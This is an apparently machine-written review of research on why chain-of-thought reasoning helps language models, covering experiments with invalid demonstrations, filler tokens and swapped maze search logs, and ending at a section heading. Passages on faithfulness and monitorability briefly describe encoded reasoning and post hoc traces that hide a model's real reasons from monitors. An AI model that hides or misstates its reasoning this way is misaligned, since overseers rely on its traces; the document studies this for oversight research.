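# Evidence that reasoning text is not what drives chain-of-thought gains

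## Chain of thought and the three explanations of why it helps

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Models often answer better when they write one, especially on arithmetic, logic puzzles and other problems with several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularised prompting models to do this, and AI companies have since trained models to write long chains of thought without being asked.

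The most obvious explanation for the gain is that the model works the problem out in writing and then uses the result. That may be all or only part of the explanation. More text also means more computation before the answer, and text that looks like reasoning may shift a model toward better ways of answering, whatever the text says. Which explanation is right matters in practice because companies and researchers read chains of thought to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it is misbehaving.

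### How a model writes one token at a time

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design in which the tokens pass through a stack of layers. At every token position and every layer the model holds a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each layer adds to that list, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different symbols, as

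hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, Aₗ is the contribution of a component called attention, and Fₗ is the contribution of a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, it draws on the hidden states at its own position and at earlier ones, while the feed-forward network works on one position alone. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces one next token.

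Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, describes inference as a cycle. The system converts the prompt into tokens, runs a forward pass, selects a token, appends it to the input and runs the next pass on the longer input, until it reaches a stopping point. Chain of thought needs no additional mechanism, because each reasoning token joins the input and later passes can draw on it just as they draw on the question.

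Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can return to the lower layers only when the model writes a token, which is appended to the input for the next pass. The number of layers therefore limits how much serial computation, where each step needs the result of the one before, a single pass can do. Parallel computation, where steps can run at the same time, can spread across many positions. A written token carries only limited information into the next pass, because the model reduces a long list of numbers to a single choice from the vocabulary.

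### One problem answered in three ways

Take a short problem. A bakery fills 23 trays with 17 rolls each and sells 158 rolls. How many are left? A model could produce the answer in any of these forms:

- Direct answer: "Answer: 233"
- Chain of thought: "23 × 17 = 391. 391 − 158 = 233. Answer: 233"
- Filler tokens: ". . . . . . . . Answer: 233"

Suppose for simplicity that each number is one token. To answer directly, the model must do the multiplication and then the subtraction within the layers of a single pass at the last position. With the chain of thought, one pass produces 391, which then becomes part of the input, so a later pass only has to do the subtraction.

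Filler tokens, such as dots or counting numbers, contain no information about the problem. The model can still do useful computation at their positions, because attention there can draw on the question. It might compute 23 × 10 at one dot and 23 × 7 at another, and the position that produces the answer can then draw on those hidden states. But every dot enters the bottom layer as the same token, whatever the model computed at the previous dot, so the dots cannot carry 391 back to the bottom layer as the written number does. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses the same three-way contrast. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) starts with a few worked examples that contain filler, then puts filler between the question and the word "Answer:".

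### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How a model came to write its reasoning affects what an experiment on that reasoning can show. A trace is one particular chain of thought, and traces can be introduced through the prompt or through training.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The user adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" or puts demonstrations before the question. Demonstrations are worked examples, usually with reasoning and an answer. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, describe learning from them as learning by inference alone. The model conditions on the examples and continues the pattern, so any effect of a demonstration relies on abilities the model already had.

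Fine-tuning on traces changes the model's parameters. Developers assemble triples of problem, trace and solution, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is therefore trained to reproduce the trace whether or not its reasoning is sound. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) lists where such traces come from. People write them, search programs log their own operations, or language models generate them and developers filter the output. Some filters check every step, but others check only the final solution, so a trace with faulty steps can pass if its solution is correct.

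Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer has no target text. The model writes its own trace and answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. Only the answer is graded, and anything in the trace that raises the chance of a correct answer can become more common, whether it is a useful intermediate result, a longer run of tokens or an opening phrase that sets the right tone. Korbak and colleagues compare these traces to a model's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their effect on the outcome. Developers can instead reward the steps themselves, which is called process supervision. This puts pressure on how the reasoning looks as well as on whether it works.

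Real models often mix these methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Kambhampati and colleagues note that DeepSeek added data and filtering for R1, which it presented as the finished model, to stop the traces from mixing English and Chinese.

### Content, computation and cue

The content explanation is that the text holds intermediate results, which later passes use. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, call this the semantic-trace hypothesis, in which the model conditions on the facts, operations and intermediate values in the trace. In the bakery problem, the useful token is "391". Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, raise the possibility of encoded reasoning, in which a model's choice of words or punctuation carries information that human readers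 miss. The content explanation would cover this too, because the gain would still come from what the tokens are.

The computation explanation attributes the gain to the extra positions, whatever tokens fill them. Each position adds another pass through the model's layers before the model must answer. Wang and Reid call this the forward-pass-computation hypothesis. Extra positions allow more parallel computation, and dots provide this as well as words do, within formal limits that theorists have studied. But a long run of serial steps requires results to re-enter at the bottom layer, and only a token that varies with the result can carry them there. Anyone who says that chain of thought helps by adding serial steps therefore partly accepts the content explanation.

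According to the cue explanation, the text or the examples switch the model into a format or habit it already has. Training data contain many textbook solutions and worked answers, and a prompt or an opening phrase may lead the model to continue in the same style. The idea stems from Min and colleagues' point that demonstrations show the range of possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the overall format, as well as correct answers. Lanham and colleagues mention a related possibility, that a thoughtful style leads the model to imitate a more careful writer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) narrows the proposed cue to a single opening word, such as "Okay", which might shift the model's hidden states towards those that accompany reasoning text from training.

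*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) makes a much stronger claim than the cue explanation. It claims that chain of thought is constrained imitation, in which the format makes the model produce text that resembles reasoning without using any abstract ability to reason. The cue explanation does not require this, because a model could need a cue to start working step by step and still do the steps well.

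All three explanations can be partly true, even of one answer. A demonstration might prompt the model to write out its sums (cue), the model might use the written 391 in the subtraction (content), and it might use the positions in between for useful work that never appears in the text (computation). How much each of the three matters could well differ between a trivia question and a long multiplication. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, discusses written tokens as external memory, as time to compute and as the trigger for a "reasoning mode". *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) gives a different theoretical account, in which demonstrations help the model retrieve a task it knows from training and chain of thought lets it combine familiar subtasks into a harder one.

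### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens when an experimenter tampers with the reasoning.

| Change | Content | Computation | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations contain wrong reasoning | The gain shrinks if the model carries the errors into its own trace | The gain stays if the model's traces stay as long | The gain stays if the examples still look like reasoning |
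| Dots replace the trace | The gain disappears | The gain stays, at least where the work is parallel | The gain disappears if the wording of the trace was the cue, but may stay if the demonstrations were |
| An experimenter alters a step midway | The answer follows the altered step | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same if the text still reads as reasoning |

None of these tests separates the explanations as cleanly as the table suggests. When the demonstrations contain mistakes, the model still writes its own reasoning. It might copy the layout of an example with bad arithmetic and then do correct arithmetic on the bakery problem. The demonstration would have worked as a cue, but the content of the model's own text could still have helped. A gain that survives wrong demonstrations is therefore good evidence about how demonstrations help, but weaker evidence about how the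 model's own trace does.

A model that has rarely seen long rows of dots may do badly with them because the input is unfamiliar, or because it never learned to use those positions. Failure would be evidence against the claim that this model uses filler on this task, but it would not show that no transformer could. Dots also remove the content and the appearance of reasoning at the same time. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a finer test, in which the model goes through the same steps but writes an asterisk in place of each step's result. This keeps the format but removes the intermediate results, so the test can help distinguish the effect of the content from the effect of the cue.

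Suppose an experimenter alters a step by changing 391 to 381. The content explanation predicts an answer of 223. If the model still answers 233, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have detected the error and redone the multiplication, which is a way of using the trace. If it answers 223, the text can steer the answer, but that alone does not show how much the text contributes when it is left unaltered. Lanham and colleagues also cut a trace off after each sentence and ask for an immediate answer, to see when the answer stops changing. In another test, they paraphrase the trace, which should remove any information encoded in its exact wording but keep its ordinary meaning.

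Boman proposes comparing five conditions on the same problem: a direct answer, the model's own trace, a correct trace from outside, a minimally corrupted trace, and an irrelevant trace of matching length. The irrelevant trace removes the content while keeping the number of positions roughly constant. Boman also warns against reading too much into any single difference, because a change in the error rate shows that the system is sensitive to that intervention, but other causes may still be at work.

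### Four questions about a trace

Even a clear result from one of these tests answers only one of four questions that people often confuse: whether a trace is valid, whether the answer causally depends on it, whether it is faithful, and whether it is useful to a monitor.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a written reasoning trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. For the bakery problem, a reader can check validity with a pocket calculator, without looking inside the model.

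Causal use means that the answer depends on the trace, so that changing the trace can change the answer. Lanham and colleagues observe that reasoning may be post hoc even when it comes before the answer. The model may have been set to answer 233 from the start, in which case the sums would be valid but have no effect on the answer.

A faithful trace accurately describes the computation or reasons behind the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A faithful trace can still contain invalid reasoning. If a model wrongly computes 23 × 17 as 381, writes that down and uses it to reach its answer, the trace is faithful despite the error.

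Causal use does not guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose the prompt mentions that the baker counted 233 rolls, and the model, relying on that remark, writes sums that arrive at 233. The answer may depend on those sums, but the trace does not mention the remark that shaped them. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. This tests causal use, so passing it makes faithfulness more plausible but does not establish it.

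*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends on the monitor as much as on the model, since a faithful trace in French does not help a monitor that cannot read French. An incomplete trace can also be useful to a monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. The trace is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow it.

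Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness does not by itself establish monitorability, or vice versa. They also distinguish both from visibility, which is whether an observer can see the reasoning at all. A company that releases only a summary of a trace may remove the hesitations and self-corrections that a monitor needs to judge how sure the model was.

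## Prompts whose worked examples contain wrong or irrelevant reasoning

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups tested chain of thought by replacing the correct reasoning in a prompt's worked examples with wrong, scrambled or off-topic reasoning and measuring how far accuracy fell. On familiar tasks it often fell surprisingly little, and people still cite these results as evidence that the content of reasoning text hardly matters. Much stronger models have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

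### The original gain and its controls

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* placed eight hand-written demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning before each question. The baseline, standard prompting, used demonstrations that gave only the answers. On the main benchmark, a set of multi-step school maths word problems called GSM8K, chain-of-thought demonstrations raised accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM 540B and from 19.7% to 63.1% for OpenAI's Codex. Small models did not benefit: PaLM 8B fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and models of that size tended to write fluent but illogical reasoning.

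The same study tested three altered prompts to find out what produced the gain. The detailed figures are for LaMDA 137B, an older Google model that scored 6.5% on GSM8K with standard prompting and 14.3% with chain of thought.

When the demonstrations contained only an equation, LaMDA scored 5.4% on GSM8K. The researchers thought GSM8K questions were too hard to turn directly into an equation. Equations did help on MAWPS, a collection of simpler word problems, where LaMDA scored 43.2% with standard prompting, 50.1% with equations alone and 57.9% with full chain of thought.

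LaMDA scored 6.4% when the reasoning was replaced with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. This is only weak evidence against the computation explanation, because LaMDA had not been trained to use dots. The dots also offered less extra computation than chain of thought does, since an equation is much shorter than a written solution.

When the worked examples gave the reasoning after the answer, LaMDA scored 6.1%, which was no improvement even though the prompt still contained all the correct reasoning. Good demonstrations in the prompt were therefore not enough to help the model use what it knew. They helped only when they led the model to write its own reasoning before it answered.

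The researchers also read samples of LaMDA's reasoning. Of 50 traces that ended in the right answer, 48 were logically and mathematically sound, and the other two reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest had major errors. Sound reasoning was associated with correct answers, which fits the content explanation but doesn't prove it, since the reasoning could still have been post hoc.

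### Leah's chocolates

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) asked whether the demonstrations had to be correct. Starting with lightly edited versions of the original demonstrations, they kept the opening sentences that restate the question and rewrote the rest so that it no longer led logically to the answer.

In one question, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. How many are left? The valid demonstration adds 32 + 42 = 74 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 + 35 = 45, and subtracts 6, which is not in the question, to get 39.

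The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. On 800 GSM8K questions it scored 15.4% with standard prompting, 48.5% with valid demonstrations and 39.5% with invalid ones.

Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping over 80–90% of the performance of chain of thought under various metrics. For GSM8K accuracy the figure is 39.5 / 48.5, or 81%. But the model would have scored 15.4% with no reasoning in the prompt at all, so a fairer measure is how much of the gain survived:

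(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1 ≈ 73%

A little over a quarter of the gain depended on valid demonstrations. The result was similar on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require the model to combine facts, such as naming the grandchild of a historical king. Scores for overlap with the correct answer were 20.6 without chain-of-thought demonstrations, 45.2 with valid ones and 39.4 with invalid ones, so invalid demonstrations produced 76% of the gain.

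On 196 of the GSM8K questions, one of the two chain-of-thought prompts led to a correct answer and the other didn't. The correct answer came from the prompt with valid demonstrations on 134 of these questions and from the one with invalid demonstrations on 62. Wang and colleagues took the 62 as a further sign that the validity of the demonstrations is not strongly connected to output quality. But a split of more than two to one over that many questions is very unlikely to be chance, so validity had a real effect, though a smaller one than most people would have guessed.

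The eight invalid arithmetic demonstrations are invalid because they use the wrong calculations. Every equation in them is correct, and seven of the eight end in the right answer. The prompt therefore still contains solutions that start from the numbers in the question and do one correct calculation at a time.

### Staying on topic and in order

Wang and colleagues then tested which features the demonstrations needed. They separated the numbers in a solution from the wording around them, and made each either irrelevant to the question or out of order. They made the numbers irrelevant by replacing 32, 42 and 35 with random values and carrying these through consistently, so that the solution to Leah's problem ended in 21. They made the wording irrelevant by putting Leah's numbers into a solution about Patricia, who is growing her hair to donate some of it. To put the steps in the wrong order,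 they shuffled the numbers or the phrases.

These are the GSM8K scores, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues report for four models:

| Reasoning in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
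| Numbers irrelevant | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Wording irrelevant | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

When the reasoning in the demonstrations was entirely irrelevant to their questions, text-davinci-002 scored 11.0%, worse than with no reasoning in the prompt. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the traces it wrote and found that 15 were irrelevant to the question, with recurring topics such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The model had copied the irrelevance of the demonstrations. Similarly, when the wording of the demonstrations was out of order, 14 of 20 traces were incoherent. The comparison with invalid reasoning is imperfect, though, because demonstrations with irrelevant numbers also end in wrong answers.

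Flan-PaLM, in the last column, behaved quite differently. Google had trained this version of PaLM on chain-of-thought solutions to arithmetic and factual questions, and none of the damaged demonstrations changed its GSM8K score by more than two points. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an improved version of text-davinci-002, fell in between, keeping 92% of its gain with invalid reasoning but almost none with irrelevant reasoning. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned most of their reasoning ability in training, and that the demonstrations mainly showed them what form the output should take. Models that already knew more about a task had less to learn from the demonstrations.

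### Wrong equations and invalid logic

A few months earlier, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) had reached a similar conclusion with PaLM 62B in *Text and Patterns*. On GSM8K, the model scored 10.1% with standard prompting and 27.4% with chain of thought. Demonstrations with false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, still gave 24.4%, preserving 83% of the gain. Replacing the numbers in the demonstrations with Greek letters gave 25.7%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggested that the model learns from the steps what kind of symbols to write, but little about how to solve the problem.

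Wang and colleagues objected that most of these alterations left the reasoning correct, because the questions changed in the same way. For example, if Leah has α chocolates in both the question and the solution, the solution is abstract but valid. This objection doesn't apply to the false equations, although they are isolated errors in solutions that otherwise make sense.

Other conditions in the same study fit better with the idea that relevance matters. When the solutions mentioned different people and objects from the questions, accuracy fell to 16.6%, a much larger drop than false sums caused. Equations without words gave 10.0%, the same as no reasoning at all, as in the LaMDA experiment. Words without equations gave 21.5%, but they still included some intermediate results. For example, a sentence might say that two toys from each parent makes four more toys.

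Critics complained that this line of work covered only a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three demonstrations with invalid reasoning but correct answers. In one, the problem was to simplify "not ((not not True))". The reasoning started from the claim that English does not permit multiple negatives, dropped one "not", later dropped another, and reached the correct value, False.

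Averaged over all the tasks, prompts with valid demonstrations scored highest, those with invalid demonstrations scored slightly lower, and those with only answers scored lowest. But no prompt type was best on every task, and chain of thought helped Codex mostly on algorithmic tasks, with small gains or even losses on language tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one model because of limited resources.

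While writing their invalid prompts, they found that the published prompts for at least three of the tasks contained errors. One switched from −41 to −61 without explanation and then multiplied −61 by −3 to get 123. The true product is 183, but 123 is the correct answer to the original problem. The prompts' writers confirmed the mistakes. Some of the published gains had therefore come from demonstrations with unnoticed errors.

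### Longer demonstrations

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, claimed that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy. They had GPT-4 add steps to the worked examples, such as restating the question, noting the current state of the problem, writing an equation and checking the answer. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 70.1% with hand-written examples, and from 65.8% to 78.8% with automatically generated ones. Shortening the examples by merging neighbouring sentences, without losing information, lowered accuracy to about that of a prompt with no examples.

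These gains were measured with the best number of steps for each dataset, and not every dataset improved. On SingleEq, a set of easy one-equation problems, longer hand-written demonstrations lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%.

To compare the effect of accuracy with that of length, Jin and colleagues put one wrong step into every demonstration. This had little effect on arithmetic, but it often disrupted the whole chain of reasoning on a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may or may not have flipped it. The arithmetic demonstrations are a weak test of whether wrong reasoning does harm, because their errors were mild. In the paper's example, the solution gives 10 + 8 = 48 instead of 10 + 38 = 48, and the next sentence gives the correct sum, so a reader would take the error for a typing mistake.

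The additional steps also had content. In the coin task, one kind of expanded demonstration recorded which way up the coin was after each person's turn, and GPT-3.5 then did the same for its own question. These intermediate results should help if the content explanation is right. Wang and Reid object more generally that Jin and colleagues changed the demonstrations but did not control the trace for the target problem. Later experiments vary the length of the model's own trace, which is a more direct test.

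### Mistakes labelled as mistakes

In all the experiments so far, the prompt presented bad reasoning as if it were good. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each of the four demonstrations gave a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. One demonstration is about how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The correct explanation gets 624. The wrong one contains the same three equations in a different order and ends with 12.

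With GPT-3.5, contrastive demonstrations raised GSM8K accuracy from 69.2% to 79.0% and Bamboogle accuracy from 40.8% to 56.8%. Gains on five other benchmarks ranged from about 4 to 14 points. In a preliminary study, several kinds of wrong explanation all helped. Accuracy on GSM8K was 76.0% with plausible but invalid reasoning and 80.2% with explanations that had irrelevant wording.

That ordering is odd if the model was learning to avoid particular errors, because GPT-3.5 was unlikely to give an off-topic explanation about someone's hair. Perhaps the contrast made the features of a good explanation clearer, or perhaps the extra worked text helped in some other way, since Chia and colleagues compare two explanations per question with one, not with two correct ones. Irrelevant reasoning had removed most or all of text-davinci-002's gain when the prompt presented it as correct, but it did no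 harm here when it was labeled and shown beside a correct explanation. That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore the content of demonstrations.

### When bad demonstrations do serious harm

GSM8K is a favourable case because the models had seen a great deal of school arithmetic in training. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, 2024) chose tasks where the model had more to learn from the prompt, such as addition in base 9. They inserted irrelevant or false statements between the correct steps of three demonstrations and left the questions and answers correct.

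With clean demonstrations, GPT-3.5 got 46.4% of the base-9 sums right. With about two false statements in each demonstration it got 23.2%, with four it got 10.1%, and with six it got 6.0%. Irrelevant facts, such as the names of the five oceans, lowered accuracy less, to 26.6% when the most were added. Across all the tasks, false statements lowered accuracy by between 2.2 and 40.4 points. On questions about family relationships, for example, it fell from 45.7% to 28.3%.

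This effect is much larger than the one Wang and colleagues found, even though the demonstrations still contained every correct step. The most likely reason is that GPT-3.5's training data included few base-9 sums, so the model had to get the procedure from the demonstrations. When a task is unfamiliar, demonstrations can evidently teach a model a new procedure as well as cue one it already has.

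However, wrong demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy even on a familiar subject. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also tested whether models could judge if a sentence about sport is plausible. Each demonstration names the player's sport, names the sport that the action belongs to and compares the two. PaLM 62B scored 93.7% with correct demonstrations, 71.1% with standard prompting and 46.0% with demonstrations that named the wrong sports, which is slightly worse than guessing. The two facts and the comparison are the whole solution to these questions, whereas a false sum in a word problem is one error in a longer solution.

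The effect of wrong reasoning also depends on the number of demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic experiment on open models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B. They swapped plus with minus and times with divide in the reasoning but kept the final answers correct. This made little difference with four or five demonstrations, as in earlier work, but with 40, accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates roughly halved. The studies from 2022 to 2024 used between three and eight demonstrations, too few for the prompt to outweigh what the models had learned in training.

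### The reasoning a model is shown and the reasoning it writes

Yang and colleagues give a formula that makes it easier to see what these experiments can establish. Let X be the demonstrations, q the question, r the trace that the model writes and a its answer. Then

P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the model writes a particular trace r, given the demonstrations X and the question. The second is the probability of an answer once the model has written that trace. Every experiment in this section changes X, but whether the model's own reasoning matters depends on how the second factor changes with r. If a model writes a good trace despite bad demonstrations, the experiment does not test the effect of a bad trace.

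In the experiment with Leah's chocolates, the model copied the form of the demonstrations but supplied the reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues found that the traces written after invalid demonstrations looked just like those written after valid ones. When the final answer was right, the model had almost always reached it by sound steps, unlike the invalid steps in the prompt. When it went wrong, it made the same kinds of mistakes, in about the same proportions, as after valid demonstrations.

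They also measured what share of the intermediate numbers in the reference solutions appeared in the model's traces. For text-davinci-002, the share was 43.9% with valid demonstrations (48.5% accuracy), 39.8% with invalid ones (39.5% accuracy) and 9.6% with irrelevant ones (11.0% accuracy). Accuracy was therefore much higher when the model wrote useful intermediate results than when it wrote irrelevant text. If anything, this favours the content explanation, although a correlation cannot show that the model needed those numbers.

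These results support the view that demonstrations act largely as cues on familiar tasks, and so do the baselines that Jin and colleagues report. GPT-3.5 scored 30.4% on GSM8K with no demonstrations and no instruction to reason. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 64.1%, and hand-written demonstrations raised it to 64.7%. If one short sentence improves the score almost as much as a set of worked solutions, the correctness of those solutions cannot add much.

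*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), which tested that instruction on earlier models, found a similar result when the worked examples came from a different subject. Worked answers to common-sense questions substantially improved performance on multiple-choice algebra, which had the same answer format, but helped much less on arithmetic problems with a different format. The plain instruction worked better in both cases.

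The instruction works by getting the model to write out its reasoning, and when LaMDA gave its answer before its reasoning, the gain disappeared. None of this rules out that the text written before the answer affects it. Training a model on bad reasoning traces is a stricter test, because the model then learns to write bad traces itself.

### Repeats on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' full set of tests on a leading model of 2025 or 2026. Apart from the work by Yang and colleagues, the nearest equivalent is *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025). They tested open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. All their prompts included an instruction to reason step by step.

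Cheng and colleagues found that prompts without demonstrations did as well as or better than prompts with them in most cases, once they corrected a grading error. Common grading software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without demonstrations often put their answer in a box, as the instruction had asked, and the software misread it. This had made demonstrations appear to help. Even solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, made little or no difference as demonstrations. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still benefited from demonstrations after the correction.

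They also damaged the demonstrations, for instance by replacing half the tokens with "XXX" or shuffling all the words. In most settings, accuracy barely changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the text blanked out. This looks like a more extreme version of the 2022 result, but it is weak evidence about what drives chain-of-thought gains, because damaging the demonstrations can't remove a gain if intact ones don't produce any.

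Demonstrations can still do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when a demonstration shares a lot of wording with the question, models trained to reason at length sometimes treat the two as equivalent and copy the demonstration's intermediate steps, or even its conclusion, into their own traces.

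## Models trained on wrong, swapped or scrambled reasoning

Fine-tuning can make a model write reasoning traces about the wrong problem. If its accuracy doesn't drop, its answers can't depend on the content of those traces.

Researchers have run versions of this test on mazes, school arithmetic and competition mathematics, with conflicting results. On mazes, small models trained on traces from unrelated problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. On arithmetic, models trained on unrelated traces did slightly worse than models trained without traces.

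### Mazes with the wrong search log

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The models used the architecture of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a much smaller vocabulary.

The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from. It scores each cell n as

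f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The log might begin "create 1 3 c0 c3", "close 1 3 c0 c3", "create 1 4 c1 c2". The last entry adds the cell (1, 4), which is one step from the start and at least two from the goal. After the log, the model writes its solution, a list of moves.

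This format is strict enough for a program to check. The program replays each operation and rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never closes the goal. It also rejects a trace whose path differs from the one the model then gives. The path doesn't have to be the shortest.

For the swapped condition, Valmeekam and colleagues kept 500,000 mazes and their correct solutions but paired each maze with the log from a different maze. They did this for loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm and for grids with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind that each model solved. Kruskal and depth-first mazes are also loop-free, while the drunkard's walk carves out open caves.

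| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

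The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. When the models trained on correct traces were tested on the kind of maze they had trained on, 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct answers came with a valid trace, as did 81.1% of the random-walls model's. But the swapped models did as well on the loop-free Wilson mazes and far better on the random-walls mazes, where they led by 33 points in one training run and 22 in a second with a different random seed.

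Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped and recovered when all of them were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that models benefit from the consistency of the traces rather than their correctness.

Correct traces may have done worse partly because they are harder to write. A real A* log depends on every wall in the maze, so one mistake can spoil the rest of it, whereas a model trained on swapped logs only has to write a plausible one. Across all the test mazes, 36% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on correct logs broke the format, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. For the random-walls models, the figures were 31% and 4%. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) also found that some correct traces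 are much better to learn from than others. On shortest-path problems, a model trained on efficient traces failed to generalise to new graphs, while one trained on traces about 75% longer succeeded.

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* logs written as English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the comparison with training on solutions alone gave the opposite result. On Wilson mazes, the model scored 99.7% after training on solutions only, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. On depth-first mazes, which it had not trained on, the scores were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%. Swapped traces gave no improvement over solutions alone on either kind of maze, while correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes. On drunkard's-walk caves, however, training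 on solutions alone gave the best score.

### School arithmetic with traces from other problems

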